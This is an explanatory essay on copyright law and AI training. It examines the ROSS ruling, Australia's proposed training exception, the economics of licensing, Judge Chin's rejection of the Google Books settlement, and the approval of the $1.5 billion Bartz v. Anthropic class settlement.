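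Still, part of the court's reasoning could apply to generative AI. The questions listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* show that Ross maintained its tool produced only non-infringing output, and it lost anyway. AI companies often make the same point about chatbots. Madigan (2026), who writes for the Copyright Alliance, took the ruling as a warning to them in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court erred on a more basic point, the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea, and there may be only a few ways to summarise a legal rule in one sentence. This objection is very important for headnotes but much less so for novels.

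### Australia's plan and the economic argument

A legislature could end the uncertainty by permitting training outright, and Australia's government has announced plans to do so. According to the Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books*, the planned legislation would let AI companies build models from the work of authors from any country without a licence. The Guild, an American writers' organisation, was collecting signatures against it in October 2026. The law matters to American authors because a developer could in principle move its training to Australia and no longer need to buy licences from them. Moving would help the developer less if other countries adopted rules like Open Future's, which apply wherever a company sells its model.

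Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, makes the economic case against requiring permission. Biga, an economist at Krakow University of Economics, wrote the brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, and Meta paid for the research. Meta has a large stake in whether permission is required, because it trains its own models and was the defendant in *Kadrey*.

The central idea is the "tragedy of the anticommons", in which a resource goes unused because too many people can each veto its use. Biga adds that AI capital moves easily, so strict rules may send developers abroad. Charging fees early might leave creators with less if the industry that would have paid them never grows.

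Biga estimates that an unrestricted right to mine text and data would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. Keeping the current opt-out would preserve €942 billion of that, compared with an opt-in system in which developers must get a licence first. Letting owners opt out would cost the remaining €258 billion. Biga considers this cost acceptable, and the brief recommends keeping the opt-out rather than allowing unrestricted mining.

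These figures deserve caution, partly because of Meta's funding. The comparison also assumes that an opt-in system would slow AI development substantially, and the €942 billion depends on the size of that slowdown. GDP doesn't show who receives the income, either. Most importantly, the anticommons argument applies only to systems with vetoes, and a levy has none. Open Future's plan would give developers easier access to the open web than the opt-out Biga defends. Biga could still object to the cost of the fee and the uncertainty of changing the law, but these real drawbacks are probably much smaller than the cost of a million negotiations.

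Another argument for free use is about competition. *ASCAP for AI*, a blog post, quotes the investor Hunter Walk's view that large payments for training data create a barrier to entry. The post is by someone who has often criticised AI companies for disregarding creators, but it agrees that compulsory payments would favour the incumbents. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily spend $50 million on licences, and may even welcome the expense, while a startup that has raised $20 million cannot afford to enter the market.

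This is a serious objection to large upfront fees. It is weaker against payments that rise with revenue, which both Open Future and the Indian committee chose, because a startup owes nothing until it has sales. At least on paper, the Indian plan would let a new company train on the same works as Google and pay later.

Rightsholders have a good argument that copyright cannot fully protect them at the output stage. An author can sue if a chatbot reproduces a chapter. But if it writes a thousand new detective stories in an afternoon, none of them a copy, the author may lose readers and have nobody to sue. The author could then have asked for money only at the training stage. The European Parliament's committee also worries that creators who cannot earn a living will stop producing the good material that future models need. Free use would save developers money now but might leave them with worse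 data later.

### How legal risk sets the price of a licence

As in the earlier example of the $12 million licence, a developer's legal risk sets the most it will pay, provided the works are worth that much to its model. Whether the two sides reach a deal also depends on the cost of a lawsuit and what the owner expects to win.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to train on a publisher's books. If it trains without a licence, the publisher will sue, and would win $100 million if the court rejected fair use. A lawsuit would cost the developer $6 million and the publisher $4 million, whoever won. If both think the publisher has a 30% chance of winning, the developer expects to lose $30 million in damages and $6 million in costs, so it will pay up to $36 million for a licence. The publisher expects to win $30 million and spend $4 million, so it will accept anything above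 $26 million. They can therefore agree on any price between $26 million and $36 million.

| Situation | Publisher's chance, as the developer sees it | Publisher's chance, as the publisher sees it | Most the developer will pay | Least the publisher will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides read the law the same way | 30% | 30% | $36 million | $26 million |
| An appeals court then favours owners in a similar case | 50% | 50% | $56 million | $46 million |
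| Courts conflict, and each side trusts the ruling it likes | 20% | 60% | $26 million | $56 million |

In the second row, one ruling has added $20 million to the price. In the third, no deal is possible because the publisher wants more than twice what the developer will pay. Something like this could easily happen while one side relies on *Bartz* and the other on *Ross*.

New legislation would change the price more sharply. If a statute permitted training, as Australia plans, the developer would pay nothing for permission, though it might still pay for clean files or access to a paywalled archive. Under a 1% levy, a developer with $2 billion in revenue would owe $20 million a year whether or not it used this publisher's books, and it would have no reason to pay the publisher again for the same right. Even a credible rumour of either law would weaken the publisher's bargaining position before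 a parliament voted.

The example also assumes a publisher that can afford to sue. A novelist with a $3,000 claim will not spend $200,000 on a lawsuit, so a developer can ignore her at almost no risk, and the price of her permission falls to nearly zero however good her books are. The researcher Nick Vincent advises people who create data not to bargain alone. One way to follow that advice is a class action. Ten thousand such novelists would have $30 million at stake, which a developer has to take seriously.

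## Can silence count as consent? The Google Books settlement

A class action gives novelists some power over a large company, but it also lets lawyers give away their rights. In the Google Books case, the lawyers for authors and publishers agreed that Google could sell millions of out-of-print books unless the owners objected. Many owners had never heard of the case, and nobody knew how to find some of them. Judge Denny Chin refused to approve the deal on 22 March 2011. His opinion, *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (2011), addresses whether a private bargain over copyright can treat silence as consent.

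### Scanning first and asking later

In 2004 Google announced agreements with several major research libraries to copy their books. It photographed the pages, turned the images into text and built a search index. Anyone who searched for a phrase in a copyrighted book saw up to three "snippets" of a few lines each, with links to places to buy or borrow the book. By 2011 Google had scanned more than 12 million books.

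*The Google Book Settlement As Copyright Reform*, by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, attributes the libraries' confidence partly to the Eleventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which courts have read to prevent copyright owners from winning damages from state universities. The University of Michigan, which is public, offered Google nearly eight million books. Harvard and Stanford, which are private and have large endowments to lose, mostly supplied books whose copyright had expired.

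Google did not ask copyright owners for permission first, though it let them opt out. According to Samuelson (2011), *Legislative Alternatives to the Google Book Settlement*, about 20% of the books that came from libraries were out of copyright, about 5% were in print and covered by contracts between Google and the owners, and the other 75% or so were still in copyright but out of print. The books in this last group were earning their owners little or nothing, and some were orphans. Estimates of the number of orphans ranged from under 500,000 to more than two million.

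The Authors Guild and three of its members filed a class action against Google in 2005, and five publishers brought a similar suit soon afterwards. Google relied on fair use, and could point to an earlier appeal ruling that let an image search engine show small copies of a photographer's pictures because they helped people find the originals. But Google was a business copying millions of whole books. Samuelson thought neither side could be sure of winning. The two sides started to negotiate in autumn 2006.

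### What the amended deal would have set up

The parties announced a $125 million settlement in October 2008. After hundreds of objections, including one from the U.S. Justice Department, they filed an amended version in November 2009. The new deal left out most foreign books and ran to 166 pages, with 162 definitions.

As part of the settlement, Google would put $45 million into a fund to pay owners for books it had already scanned. Owners who filed claims would receive at least $60 for each book scanned before 5 May 2009, and could receive up to $300 a book if few came forward. Leaving aside smaller payments for items such as forewords, the fund would cover 750,000 books at $60 or 150,000 at $300. Google promised to add money if $45 million was not enough for the minimum payments. The lawyers for the two groups were due to receive $45.5 million, which, as Samuelson pointed out, was more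 than the fund for all the owners.

The rest of the deal allowed Google to sell online access to individual books, sell libraries a subscription to the whole collection and place advertising beside the pages. Each public library would get one terminal with free access.

If a book's owner said nothing, Google's rights depended on whether the book was still in print. Google could index the text of an in-print book but could not show any of it. For an out-of-print book, Google could show readers up to 20% of the text free and sell access to the rest. An owner who came forward could stop the sales at any time.

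If Google sold access to one of these books for $10, it would first deduct $1 for its operating costs. Rightsholders would get 70% of the remaining $9, or $6.30, and Google would keep $2.70. Google's total share, including its costs, would be $3.70.

The $6.30 would go to a new collecting society called the Book Rights Registry, which would find the owners and divide the money between authors and publishers. Google would provide $34.5 million to cover both starting the registry and notifying the class. Authors and publishers would have equal numbers of seats on the registry's board.

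An official called the Unclaimed Works Fiduciary would make some decisions, including on price, for owners who had not come forward. The parties added this post to address a conflict of interest in the original deal, which would have given registered owners a share of the money earned by unregistered owners' books. Under the amended deal, the Registry could spend some unclaimed money after five years on looking for the owners, and after ten years it could give the rest to literacy charities.

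### Why Judge Chin refused to approve it

Chin began with nine factors that courts in New York use to decide whether a class settlement is fair. Most favoured approval. Experienced lawyers had negotiated the deal at arm's length, a trial would be slow and costly, and the authors might lose. Given those risks, he found the settlement amount well within a reasonable range.

Two factors counted against the deal. Google could easily afford a larger judgment, but Chin gave this little weight. The class's reaction mattered more. The court received about 500 submissions, most of them against the deal, and some 6,800 class members opted out, which Chin considered an extremely high number.

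The class lawyers replied that objections were few for a class of hundreds of thousands or even millions. In a class of one million, 6,800 people would be less than 1%. But some people stay in a class because they approve of the deal, and others because they do not care or have never heard of it, so the figures are weak evidence of what the silent majority wanted.

Judge Chin was satisfied with the notice because the parties had sent more than 1.26 million individual notices in 36 languages and the case had received enormous publicity. Yet later in the opinion he wrote that many authors would probably not know to come forward. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who followed the case closely, noted the tension in *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion*, a post on his blog, The Laboratorium. Both statements can be true if notice only has to be as good as is practicable, but then good notice is weak evidence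 that a particular silent owner agreed.

Chin's main objection was that the deal would license Google to sell books for decades to come, which he held went beyond what a court may approve under Rule 23, the federal rule on class actions. He had no such objection to settling claims over past scanning, and the Justice Department also thought that part was appropriate.

One of his reasons was that Congress, rather than "private, self-interested parties", should decide who looks after orphan books, on what terms and with what safeguards. Congress had considered bills on orphan works in 2006 and 2008 but had not passed them, and the class lawyers and Google were in effect proposing to settle the matter by contract instead.

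The deal also went far beyond the lawsuit. A class can give up claims that were not in its complaint, but only if they arise from the same facts as the case. The authors had sued over scanning and snippets. Google had not sold complete copies of their books without permission, and its lawyer told the court that it would not have tried to defend doing so. The settlement would have let Google sell such copies, a right it could not have won at trial.

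The class lawyers argued that every class action binds people who never respond. Chin answered that silent members of an ordinary class lose a claim to compensation for something that has already happened, but in this case their silence would also have licensed future use of their property. Copyright normally gives owners the right to keep others from using their work even if they do nothing, but under the settlement owners who did nothing would have lost that right.

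One objector, Margaret Jane Ross, gave her own family as an example. Her grandfather self-published his memoir, *Dust and Snow*, in 1988 and died in the 1990s, leaving the copyright to his three daughters. Google would probably have been unable to trace the publisher and treated the book as an orphan, even though the family knew who owned the copyright.

Google pointed out that owners could withdraw their books at any time, a right that most class actions do not offer. That right protected Ross, who knew about the case, but it would not have helped a cousin who had inherited a similar memoir and never heard of the settlement.

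Chin also doubted that the negotiators could represent everyone in the class. Academic authors usually want as many readers as possible, and many would have preferred orphan books to be free, whereas the Authors Guild and the publishers' association wanted revenue. The owners of unclaimed books had the weakest position. The parties had little reason to look for them, because any owner who came forward might withdraw a book that Google could otherwise sell. The Unclaimed Works Fiduciary was supposed to help these owners, but Grimmelmann noted that the settlement did not require the post to carry enforceable fiduciary duties.

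A separate objection was that the settlement broke a section of the Copyright Act that stops governments and other organisations from seizing an author's copyright. Chin found the idea troubling but did not rule on the objection. Grimmelmann thought the section did not apply, since a licence leaves the author as the owner.

Finally, the deal would in effect have given Google a monopoly over unclaimed books. Google's licence was formally non-exclusive, so a living author who registered could also license Amazon. But Amazon could not get a licence for an orphan book, because nobody could sign it. A rival's library subscription would have lacked these books and could not have competed well with Google's. Chin also worried that Google could stop other search engines from indexing unclaimed books, which would strengthen its position in online search.

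Chin took the concerns about readers' privacy seriously but did not think they were enough on their own to reject the deal. France, Germany and many foreign authors said that the settlement would violate international law. Chin did not need to decide whether it would, but he treated their opposition as another reason to leave the matter to Congress.

The ruling is narrower than this list suggests. According to The Laboratorium, the release of claims over Google's future acts was the only objection Chin treated as enough to defeat the deal, and his legal analysis of that objection takes up about five of the opinion's 48 pages. He did not hold that the settlement broke antitrust law or that a class settlement can never license anything.

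### Why opt-in would have removed most of the books

Chin suggested that the parties switch to an opt-in settlement, which would have answered many of the objections. Ross's family could then have ignored the settlement and kept its rights.

Marybeth Peters, who ran the U.S. Copyright Office until 2010, reported in *The Amended Google Book Settlement* (2011) that Google had repeatedly rejected opt-in because it would reduce the number of books too much.

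The figures support Google on this point. About three quarters of the library scans were in copyright but out of print, and Google would have had to ask for permission book by book. Samuelson cites an estimate that clearing the rights would cost more than $1,000 per book. If Google kept $3.70 of each $10 sale, it would have to sell more than 270 copies of a book to recover that cost alone. Few books that had been out of print for decades were likely to sell that well. Google could not have got permission at all for true orphans, because their rights holders could not be found.

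An opt-in settlement would also have added little to what Google already had. More than 40,000 publishers had joined a separate programme where they could allow Google to show and sell their books. The settlement was valuable mainly because it included owners who would not have responded to a request to opt in.

### How far a class can sign away the future

Another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, had upheld a forward-looking settlement nine years earlier, in *Uhl v. Thoroughbred Technology & Telecommunications* (2002), and Chin acknowledged the case in a footnote. A company called T-Cubed had announced plans to lay fibre-optic cable along a railway. Owners of the land beside the track argued that the railway's rights over their land did not extend to cables. Under the settlement, the whole class of landowners would grant the missing rights in return for shares in a new company that would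 own some of the fibre and earn royalties.

*Future Conduct and the Limits of Class-Action Settlements* (Grimmelmann, 2013) offers a test to explain why landowners can sell future rights through a class action but authors cannot. A class should be able to give up a claim over future conduct only if it could have lost that claim at trial.

T-Cubed had announced exactly what it planned to do, and a trial would have decided whether the landowners could stop the cables. Google could have won the right to scan books and show snippets, but no verdict in the lawsuit against it would have let it sell complete copies. Under Grimmelmann's test, the class could therefore have accepted a fee for future scanning and snippets, but could not have licensed the sale of complete copies.

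The test is a scholar's proposal, and courts describe their own reasoning less precisely. It also doesn't guarantee a fair bargain. Grimmelmann saw "more than a whiff of collusion" in *Uhl*, where the class agreed to terms on the day it sued. He wants courts to examine any release of future conduct especially closely, even if it passes his test.

Such a release calls for caution partly because it changes how a company behaves. Grimmelmann imagines a soup company that has given its customers food poisoning. It pays those who fell ill, and in return all its customers give up their claims over past and future soup. The company then has less reason to keep the next batch clean. Compensation for the first illness may also be far too low for a worse one later. Similarly, authors in 2009 would have had to guess what digital access to their books might be worth in 2060.

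The Google deal could have lasted even longer, because it was due to expire only when the last copyright in the covered books expired. If an author in the class died in 2050, the settlement could still have governed her books in 2120.

In August 2011 the appeals court above Chin's ruled on a similar settlement, in *In re Literary Works in Electronic Databases Copyright Litigation*. Freelance writers had sued publishers and databases for selling their articles online without permission. Under the settlement, the databases would pay $10 million to $18 million and could keep selling the articles. Writers who refused to allow future sales could stay in the settlement but would receive 35% less.

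The court did not object to the release of future claims. The databases had been selling these articles for years, and a trial would have decided whether they could continue. The ruling fits Grimmelmann's test on this point, and it means Chin's decision does not rule out every settlement that releases future claims.

The court rejected the deal for another reason: the writers' interests conflicted. Writers were due $150 for an article registered with the U.S. Copyright Office, and $1,500 or more for some, while payments for unregistered articles started at $5. If claims came to more than $18 million, payments for unregistered articles would be cut first. The same representatives had negotiated for all the writers. The court held that those with only unregistered articles needed their own representation, since every dollar saved on their claims left more for the others.

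This reasoning comes from *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a class settlement over asbestos. Some members were already ill and wanted generous payments at once. Others had been exposed to asbestos but were still healthy, and needed a fund that would last for decades and keep up with inflation. The same people could not properly bargain for both groups. The Court found "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" for these groups.

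The 1984 Agent Orange settlement shows what can go wrong. Chemical companies settled claims by Vietnam veterans over exposure to the herbicide, but, as Grimmelmann recounts, the deal provided no payments for veterans who died or became disabled after 1994. By the time some veterans developed cancer later in the 1990s, the money was gone, yet under the settlement's terms they still could not sue. An appeals court later let two of them sue because nobody had adequately represented them.

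Courts can often deal with a divided class by giving each group its own lawyer. That would have helped the freelancers with unregistered articles, who could have told a lawyer what they wanted. It would have done less for the owners of orphan books, because their lawyer would have had no clients to consult and would have had to guess whether they wanted to be paid, to be read or to be left alone.

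### Was one seller better than none?

The Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge (2010), in *Why the Google Books Settlement is Procompetitive*, thought that critics were making the wrong comparison. In a shorter essay, Elhauge argued that a court should compare the settlement with what would happen without it, not with an imagined better deal. The settlement would let at least one company legally sell orphan books, which nobody could do otherwise. A student who wanted one of these books would be better off even if Google charged a high price.

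Elhauge also argued that the settlement would not stop competition. If a rival offered a new edition of an out-of-print book, the book would count as commercially available and Google would lose its automatic right to sell it. The Laboratorium's *Einer Elhauge Is a Clever, Clever Man* (2009) replied that this missed the main antitrust concerns, which were cooperation among copyright owners and Google's exclusive access to unclaimed books. The reply is convincing for orphan works, because a rival cannot publish a new edition without permission from an owner who cannot be found.

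Randal Picker (2009), in *The Google Book Search Settlement*, objected to how Google would set prices. Competition between owners tends to push prices down towards costs, but under the deal Google would use an algorithm designed to maximise revenue from each book. Picker agreed that access to so many books would be a great benefit, but told Congress that a good product does not exempt a company from antitrust law.

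An article in Communications of the ACM added that the Registry was unlikely to restrain Google. The Registry would collect 63% of the revenue, so it had little reason to object to high prices, and the libraries that would pay them had no seat on its board.

*The Google Book Settlement and the Fair Use Counterfactual* (Sag, 2011) compared the deal with the most likely result of a trial. Sag expected a court to find that scanning and snippets were fair use as long as owners could opt out. On that view, much of the settlement gave Google what it would have won anyway. But owners would also get cash and a share of sales, which a fair use ruling would not have given them, and readers would get access to complete books.

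Sag accepted that the settlement would help only Google, while a fair use ruling would help anyone who wanted to build a book search engine. Letting the Registry license orphan books to other companies too would have been better for competition. Sag explained that the parties could not simply add this to the deal, because a lawsuit between authors and Google cannot easily create a licence between absent owners and Amazon. Better drafting could not easily have removed the monopoly, because it came from the use of a class action.

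Samuelson and Grimmelmann thought the more important issue was who gets to change the law. Samuelson, who objected to the deal on behalf of academic authors, said it was in effect a compulsory licence for one company. She recalls that Dan Clancy, the engineering director of Google's project, tried to win her support by arguing that Congress was too dysfunctional to solve the problem. She shared some of that scepticism and thought parts of the reform might serve the public, but she doubted that a class action was a proper way to achieve it.

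She preferred legislation, possibly an extended collective licence, which would remain under government oversight. A court would have reviewed the Google deal once, at the start. After that the parties would have run it privately, and nearly every dispute would have gone to compulsory arbitration. An owner who later found the terms unfair could not have asked a regulator to improve them.

Grimmelmann (2011), in *Google Books Issues Require Legislative Copyright Reform, Not a Class-Action Settlement*, praised the deal as a clever way to make orphan books available but feared what other lawyers would do with the method. If a class action could rewrite the rules of publishing, a class action by all workers against their employers could rewrite the pension system. The parties' legal theory had no obvious limit that would prevent this, far-fetched as it sounds.

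Elhauge's argument is strongest if nobody else was going to make these books available, and the critics' is strongest if Congress or a competitor would otherwise have done so on terms open to everyone. In 2011 nobody knew which was more likely. Shortly before the ruling, Sag had warned that rejecting the settlement was as likely to be a lost opportunity as to lead to a good law.

### What followed, and what it cost

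Grimmelmann expected the parties to come back with a smaller settlement that Chin would approve, but they never did. In 2012 the publishers made a private agreement with Google that let each publisher decide whether to keep its books in the collection. The agreement did not need a judge's approval because it bound only those who signed it. The authors continued to sue.

In November 2013 Chin ruled that Google's scanning, indexing and snippets were fair use, so Google owed the authors nothing. The appeals court upheld his decision in October 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

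An author with one scanned book had therefore lost a payment of $60 to $300 and any share of later sales, which might have been worth much more. Grimmelmann roughly estimated that the settlement could bring in $135 million a year, assuming that half the American book market moved to e-books, that Google won a tenth of the e-book market, and that a tenth of Google's sales came from books in the settlement. Rightsholders' 63% share would have been about $85 million. The estimate could easily be far too high or far too low, and some of the money would have belonged to owners who never claimed it.

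Readers lost more. The Registry, the bookstore, the library subscription and the free terminals were never created. People can search millions of out-of-print books but can read only a few lines of most of them. A student far from a large research library may discover that the book they need exists but have no practical way to read it.

University libraries had pooled their copies of Google's scans in a shared digital library called HathiTrust, and the Authors Guild sued them too. In 2012 a court held that fair use allowed the libraries to give people with print disabilities access to the full text. The ruling achieved part of what the settlement's supporters had hoped for, but only for those readers.

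Chin left the problem of orphan works to Congress, which passed no general law on them in the decade after his ruling. This weakens the argument that courts should always step back because a legislature can produce something better. A better law was possible, but people waiting for these books could not read them in the meantime.

Approval would have had drawbacks too, although they are less obvious. HathiTrust's experience suggests that many supposedly orphan books have owners. The libraries drew up a list of such books that they planned to make available, and authors quickly found serious mistakes. It even included a book by Walter Lippmann, one of the best-known American journalists of the twentieth century. The libraries suspended the plan before releasing any of the books. Under the settlement, Google could have sold such books until their owners noticed.

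The fair use rulings, unlike the settlement, also let any company build a similar book search engine without asking Google. AI developers rely on the same precedent when they defend training on books, though whether that is a benefit depends on one's view of free training.

On balance, Chin was right to reject the deal. He could not assume that silent owners had agreed to sell their books, and approval would have given Google an advantage that no later court was likely to undo. But the rejection did considerable harm, mainly to readers and to authors who would gladly have taken $6.30 for a book that was earning nothing. A narrower settlement could have paid for past copying without licensing future sales, as the authors' settlement with Anthropic later did. Google had little reason to offer one after it won on fair use.

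## Why the authors' settlement with Anthropic was approved

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. Their case ended in a $1.5 billion class settlement, which a federal judge in California approved on 20 July 2026. Like the Google Books deal, it binds copyright owners who did not opt out. The judge approved it largely because it pays for past copying of books on a fixed list and gives Anthropic no right to use them in future.

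### Why Anthropic settled

Anthropic had downloaded two online collections of pirated books, LibGen in 2021 and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in 2022. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that training was fair use but keeping a pirated library was not, which left the piracy claims for trial. In July he certified a class, which allowed the three writers who had sued to represent other copyright owners. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that he certified the class only for the piracy claims, so his ruling on training did not bind the rest of the class.

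Certification greatly increased the amount at stake. American courts can award statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work, without proof of loss. The usual minimum is $750 a work, but it falls to $200 if the infringer reasonably believed its use was lawful. The maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. The class eventually covered 482,460 works, so Anthropic could have owed about $96 million at the lowest rate, $362 million at $750 a work, or $72 billion at the highest.

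Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the class certification, arguing that it created "inordinate pressure" to settle whatever the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Anthropic did face pressure, but the authors also had reasons to settle. The appeals court could have reversed the certification, the authors could have lost at trial, and a judge could have reduced an excessive award. The two sides agreed on the main terms on 25 August 2025, while Anthropic's request was pending.

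### What Judge Alsup demanded

Alsup held hearings on 8 and 25 September and granted preliminary approval at the second, on condition that the lawyers improve the notice to the class. He explained his reasons in the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

One of Alsup's concerns was that a book might fit the class definition but be missing from the list used to contact owners. Its owner might never receive a letter, and it would be unclear whether she had lost her right to sue. The final definition therefore says that "only works included on the Works List are in the Class". At Alsup's suggestion, the parties also agreed that every listed book met the conditions on registration, publication and downloading, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights.

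The notice had to include the full text of the release and clear instructions for opting out. Alsup told the lawyers to remove the remaining promises of a guaranteed payment and wording that might discourage people from contacting the court. The class lawyers also agreed to take their fees in step with payments to the class.

Another problem was that an author and a publisher often both own rights in a book, and either could opt it out of the settlement for both of them. Whoever opted out might then demand money from the other to put the book back in, so the notice had to forbid such deals.

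When the parties later asked to extend the notice deadline, Alsup replied in his *Order on Joint Motion to Extend the Notice Deadline* (2025) that they should make the changes and send the notice to the class, and that he did not want to see it again. A judge cannot rewrite a settlement, but Alsup got much of what he wanted by making it a condition of his approval.

He has since retired, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case, held the final hearing on 14 May 2026 and wrote the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

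### Who is in the class

The class consists of the legal and beneficial owners of the right to reproduce the listed books. A beneficial owner is typically an author who has given that right to a publisher in return for royalties. A book could be listed only if it met all these conditions:

- It was in the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded.
- It had an ISBN, the standard book number, or an ASIN, Amazon's product number.
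- Its owner registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of first publication.
- The registration also came before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication.

A novel published in March 2020 and registered that May could qualify, but one published in 2019 and registered in 2023 could not, because it was registered after the download.

The registration rules gave owners of the listed books similar legal claims. Owners who register in time can seek statutory damages, and courts presume that the facts on an early registration certificate are correct. Leaving out unregistered books also avoided the conflict between registered and unregistered works that defeated the freelance writers' settlement in 2011. Every listed work gets the same amount, which Alsup thought fair because the evidence showed that Anthropic had pirated them all in the same way.

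Registration also made owners easier to find. By October 2025 the administrator had contact details for at least one possible owner of more than 99% of the works. The settlement therefore mostly avoided the orphan works problem of the Google Books deal, but it offers little guidance on how to license books that lack such records.

### Why the release licenses nothing

Class members give up claims over how Anthropic obtained and copied the listed books before 25 August 2025. They keep all claims about what Anthropic's models produce, including past output, and about the company's conduct from that date on.

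Suppose Claude reproduced a chapter of a listed novel in 2024. The novelist can still sue over the chapter, but not over the pirated copy Anthropic had downloaded. If Anthropic downloads another pirated copy in 2027, she can sue over that too. If it buys and scans the book for training instead, she can sue, but she would have to persuade a court to reject Alsup's view that this is fair use.

The deal was easier to approve than Google's mainly because it settles past claims, which Chin had been willing to allow, without licensing future sales. One objector complained that the release was too narrow because it covered only past conduct, but Martínez-Olguín answered that a narrow release helps the class.

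The release covers past copying for training, although the claims certified for trial concerned only piracy. Courts often allow a release to go beyond the certified claims when the additional claims arise from the same facts. An author who wanted to challenge Anthropic's earlier use of a listed book for training had to opt out of the settlement.

The settlement licenses nothing, so it does not decide whether Anthropic should pay to train on a book in future, or how much. Two objectors asked for licensing schemes, and the court said these went beyond the settlement. It said the same of requests for source attribution and for deletion of models, though Anthropic must destroy its pirated files.

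The payment of about $3,000 a book reflects the risk of statutory damages for piracy, so it is a poor guide to the price of a training licence. Anthropic also told the court that it had not used either pirated collection to train any commercially released language model. Alsup noted that the payment was about ten times the most Google had offered for a scanned book. But Google's deal also promised owners a share of future sales, in return for rights that Anthropic does not get.

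### What the response says about consent

The administrator sent notices by post and email to 594,945 possible class members. The notices to 506,194 of them, or 85%, did not come back as undeliverable, and those members were connected with 99.5% of the listed works. The share of works can be higher than the share of members because a work counts as reached if its publisher got the notice, even if its author did not.

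By 16 April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. The Authors Guild puts the usual claim rate in class actions at around 10%. The 91.3% figure counts works rather than owners, and a book is included even if only its publisher claimed it. Still, it is much better evidence of consent than the Google Books court had, because claimants had to act to be paid, and most of them presumably preferred the money to a lawsuit of their own.

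The court counted 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, and received 54 objections or comments. The Google Books case drew far more of both, though its class was probably larger.

The owners of the remaining 40,000 or so works neither claimed nor opted out. They have lost their claims over the past copying and will receive nothing. Their share, about $115 million, goes to the owners who claimed. The original Google Books deal had a similar conflict of interest, but the harm is smaller in Anthropic's case because the silent owners lose one payment and keep control of their books. Returning the money to Anthropic would have been worse, since the company would have gained whenever a notice failed.

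If one owner claims a book and names a co-owner, the co-owner also gets a cheque under the plan, even without filing a claim. This protects some authors who did not file a claim but whose publishers did.

A few owners asked to leave the settlement after the deadline of 9 February 2026, and the court made exceptions only for people who learned of the case soon enough to ask. Laura Esquivel, a Spanish-speaking author in Mexico, heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline. She could not understand the notice, and after a stroke she did not send her opt-out request until the end of March. The court accepted it, along with one from her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, who said he had never received the notice. It refused a request from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, who had waited until 30 June even though the administrator had posted him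 three notices.

### How the court answered the objections

Many objectors thought $3,000 was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not realistically weighed the risks. The authors could have won nothing at trial, and even a verdict worth billions might not have survived an appeal.

The gross settlement is about $3,109 per listed work. If the class had an even chance of winning at trial, it would have needed an average award above $6,200 per work for a trial to have a higher expected value, before counting legal costs and years of delay. A jury might have awarded that if it found the piracy wilful. But a study cited to Alsup found that $750 was the most common award in copyright cases, so the court had good reason to consider the settlement adequate.

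Other objectors criticised the notice. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement update* reports complaints of late delivery and conflicts of interest among the lawyers. Some class members told the court that the notice steered people towards claiming and left unclear what their claims might be worth. Martínez-Olguín pointed out that it gave the full range of possible damages and explained how to opt out, and that the court had reviewed the wording several times. She added that the notice period was longer than the court's guidelines required.

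She told owners who wanted their books added to the list that they had no standing to object because they were outside the class, and that they kept their claims because the settlement did not cover their books.

This was less satisfying for authors who had registered several books together. At the May hearing, one class member said that the list counted each registration number as a single work even if it covered several books, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026). An author who had registered five novellas under one number might therefore receive one payment, while an author who had registered five separately received five. The court treated this as another request to add works and answered that claims over works not on the list survive. That protects the author's right to sue over the missing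 novellas but does not explain why registering them separately should be worth about $12,000 more.

### From $1.5 billion to an author's share

The court approved deductions of about $122 million. The figures below ignore interest.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Class lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' past expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
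| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
| Left for owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Divided among all 482,460 listed works | about $2,855 each |
| Divided among the 440,490 claimed works | about $3,127 each |

The last line is the relevant one for claimants because the money is shared among claimed works. *Anthropic Settlement Update*, from the authors' watchdog Writer Beware, reproduces the same calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan. The payment could rise slightly, because the court must approve every withdrawal from the reserve and the administrator may not need all of it.

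The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought either amount would be a windfall. She took the value of their hours at their normal rates, about $27 million, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reward the result and the risk of earning nothing. Awarding this amount instead of the $300 million first requested added about $450 to the payment for each claimed work. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) calculates that the lawyers will receive about $2,953 an hour, nearly as much as the owners of each book will share. The court is holding back 10% of the fee until the parties report how they distributed the money.

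For most books from trade publishers and university presses, the claim form offers an equal split between author and publisher. On a payment of $3,127, each would get about $1,564, and two co-authors would share the author's half, getting about $782 each. An author who holds all the rights, perhaps because the book was self-published or the publisher has returned them, gets the full amount.

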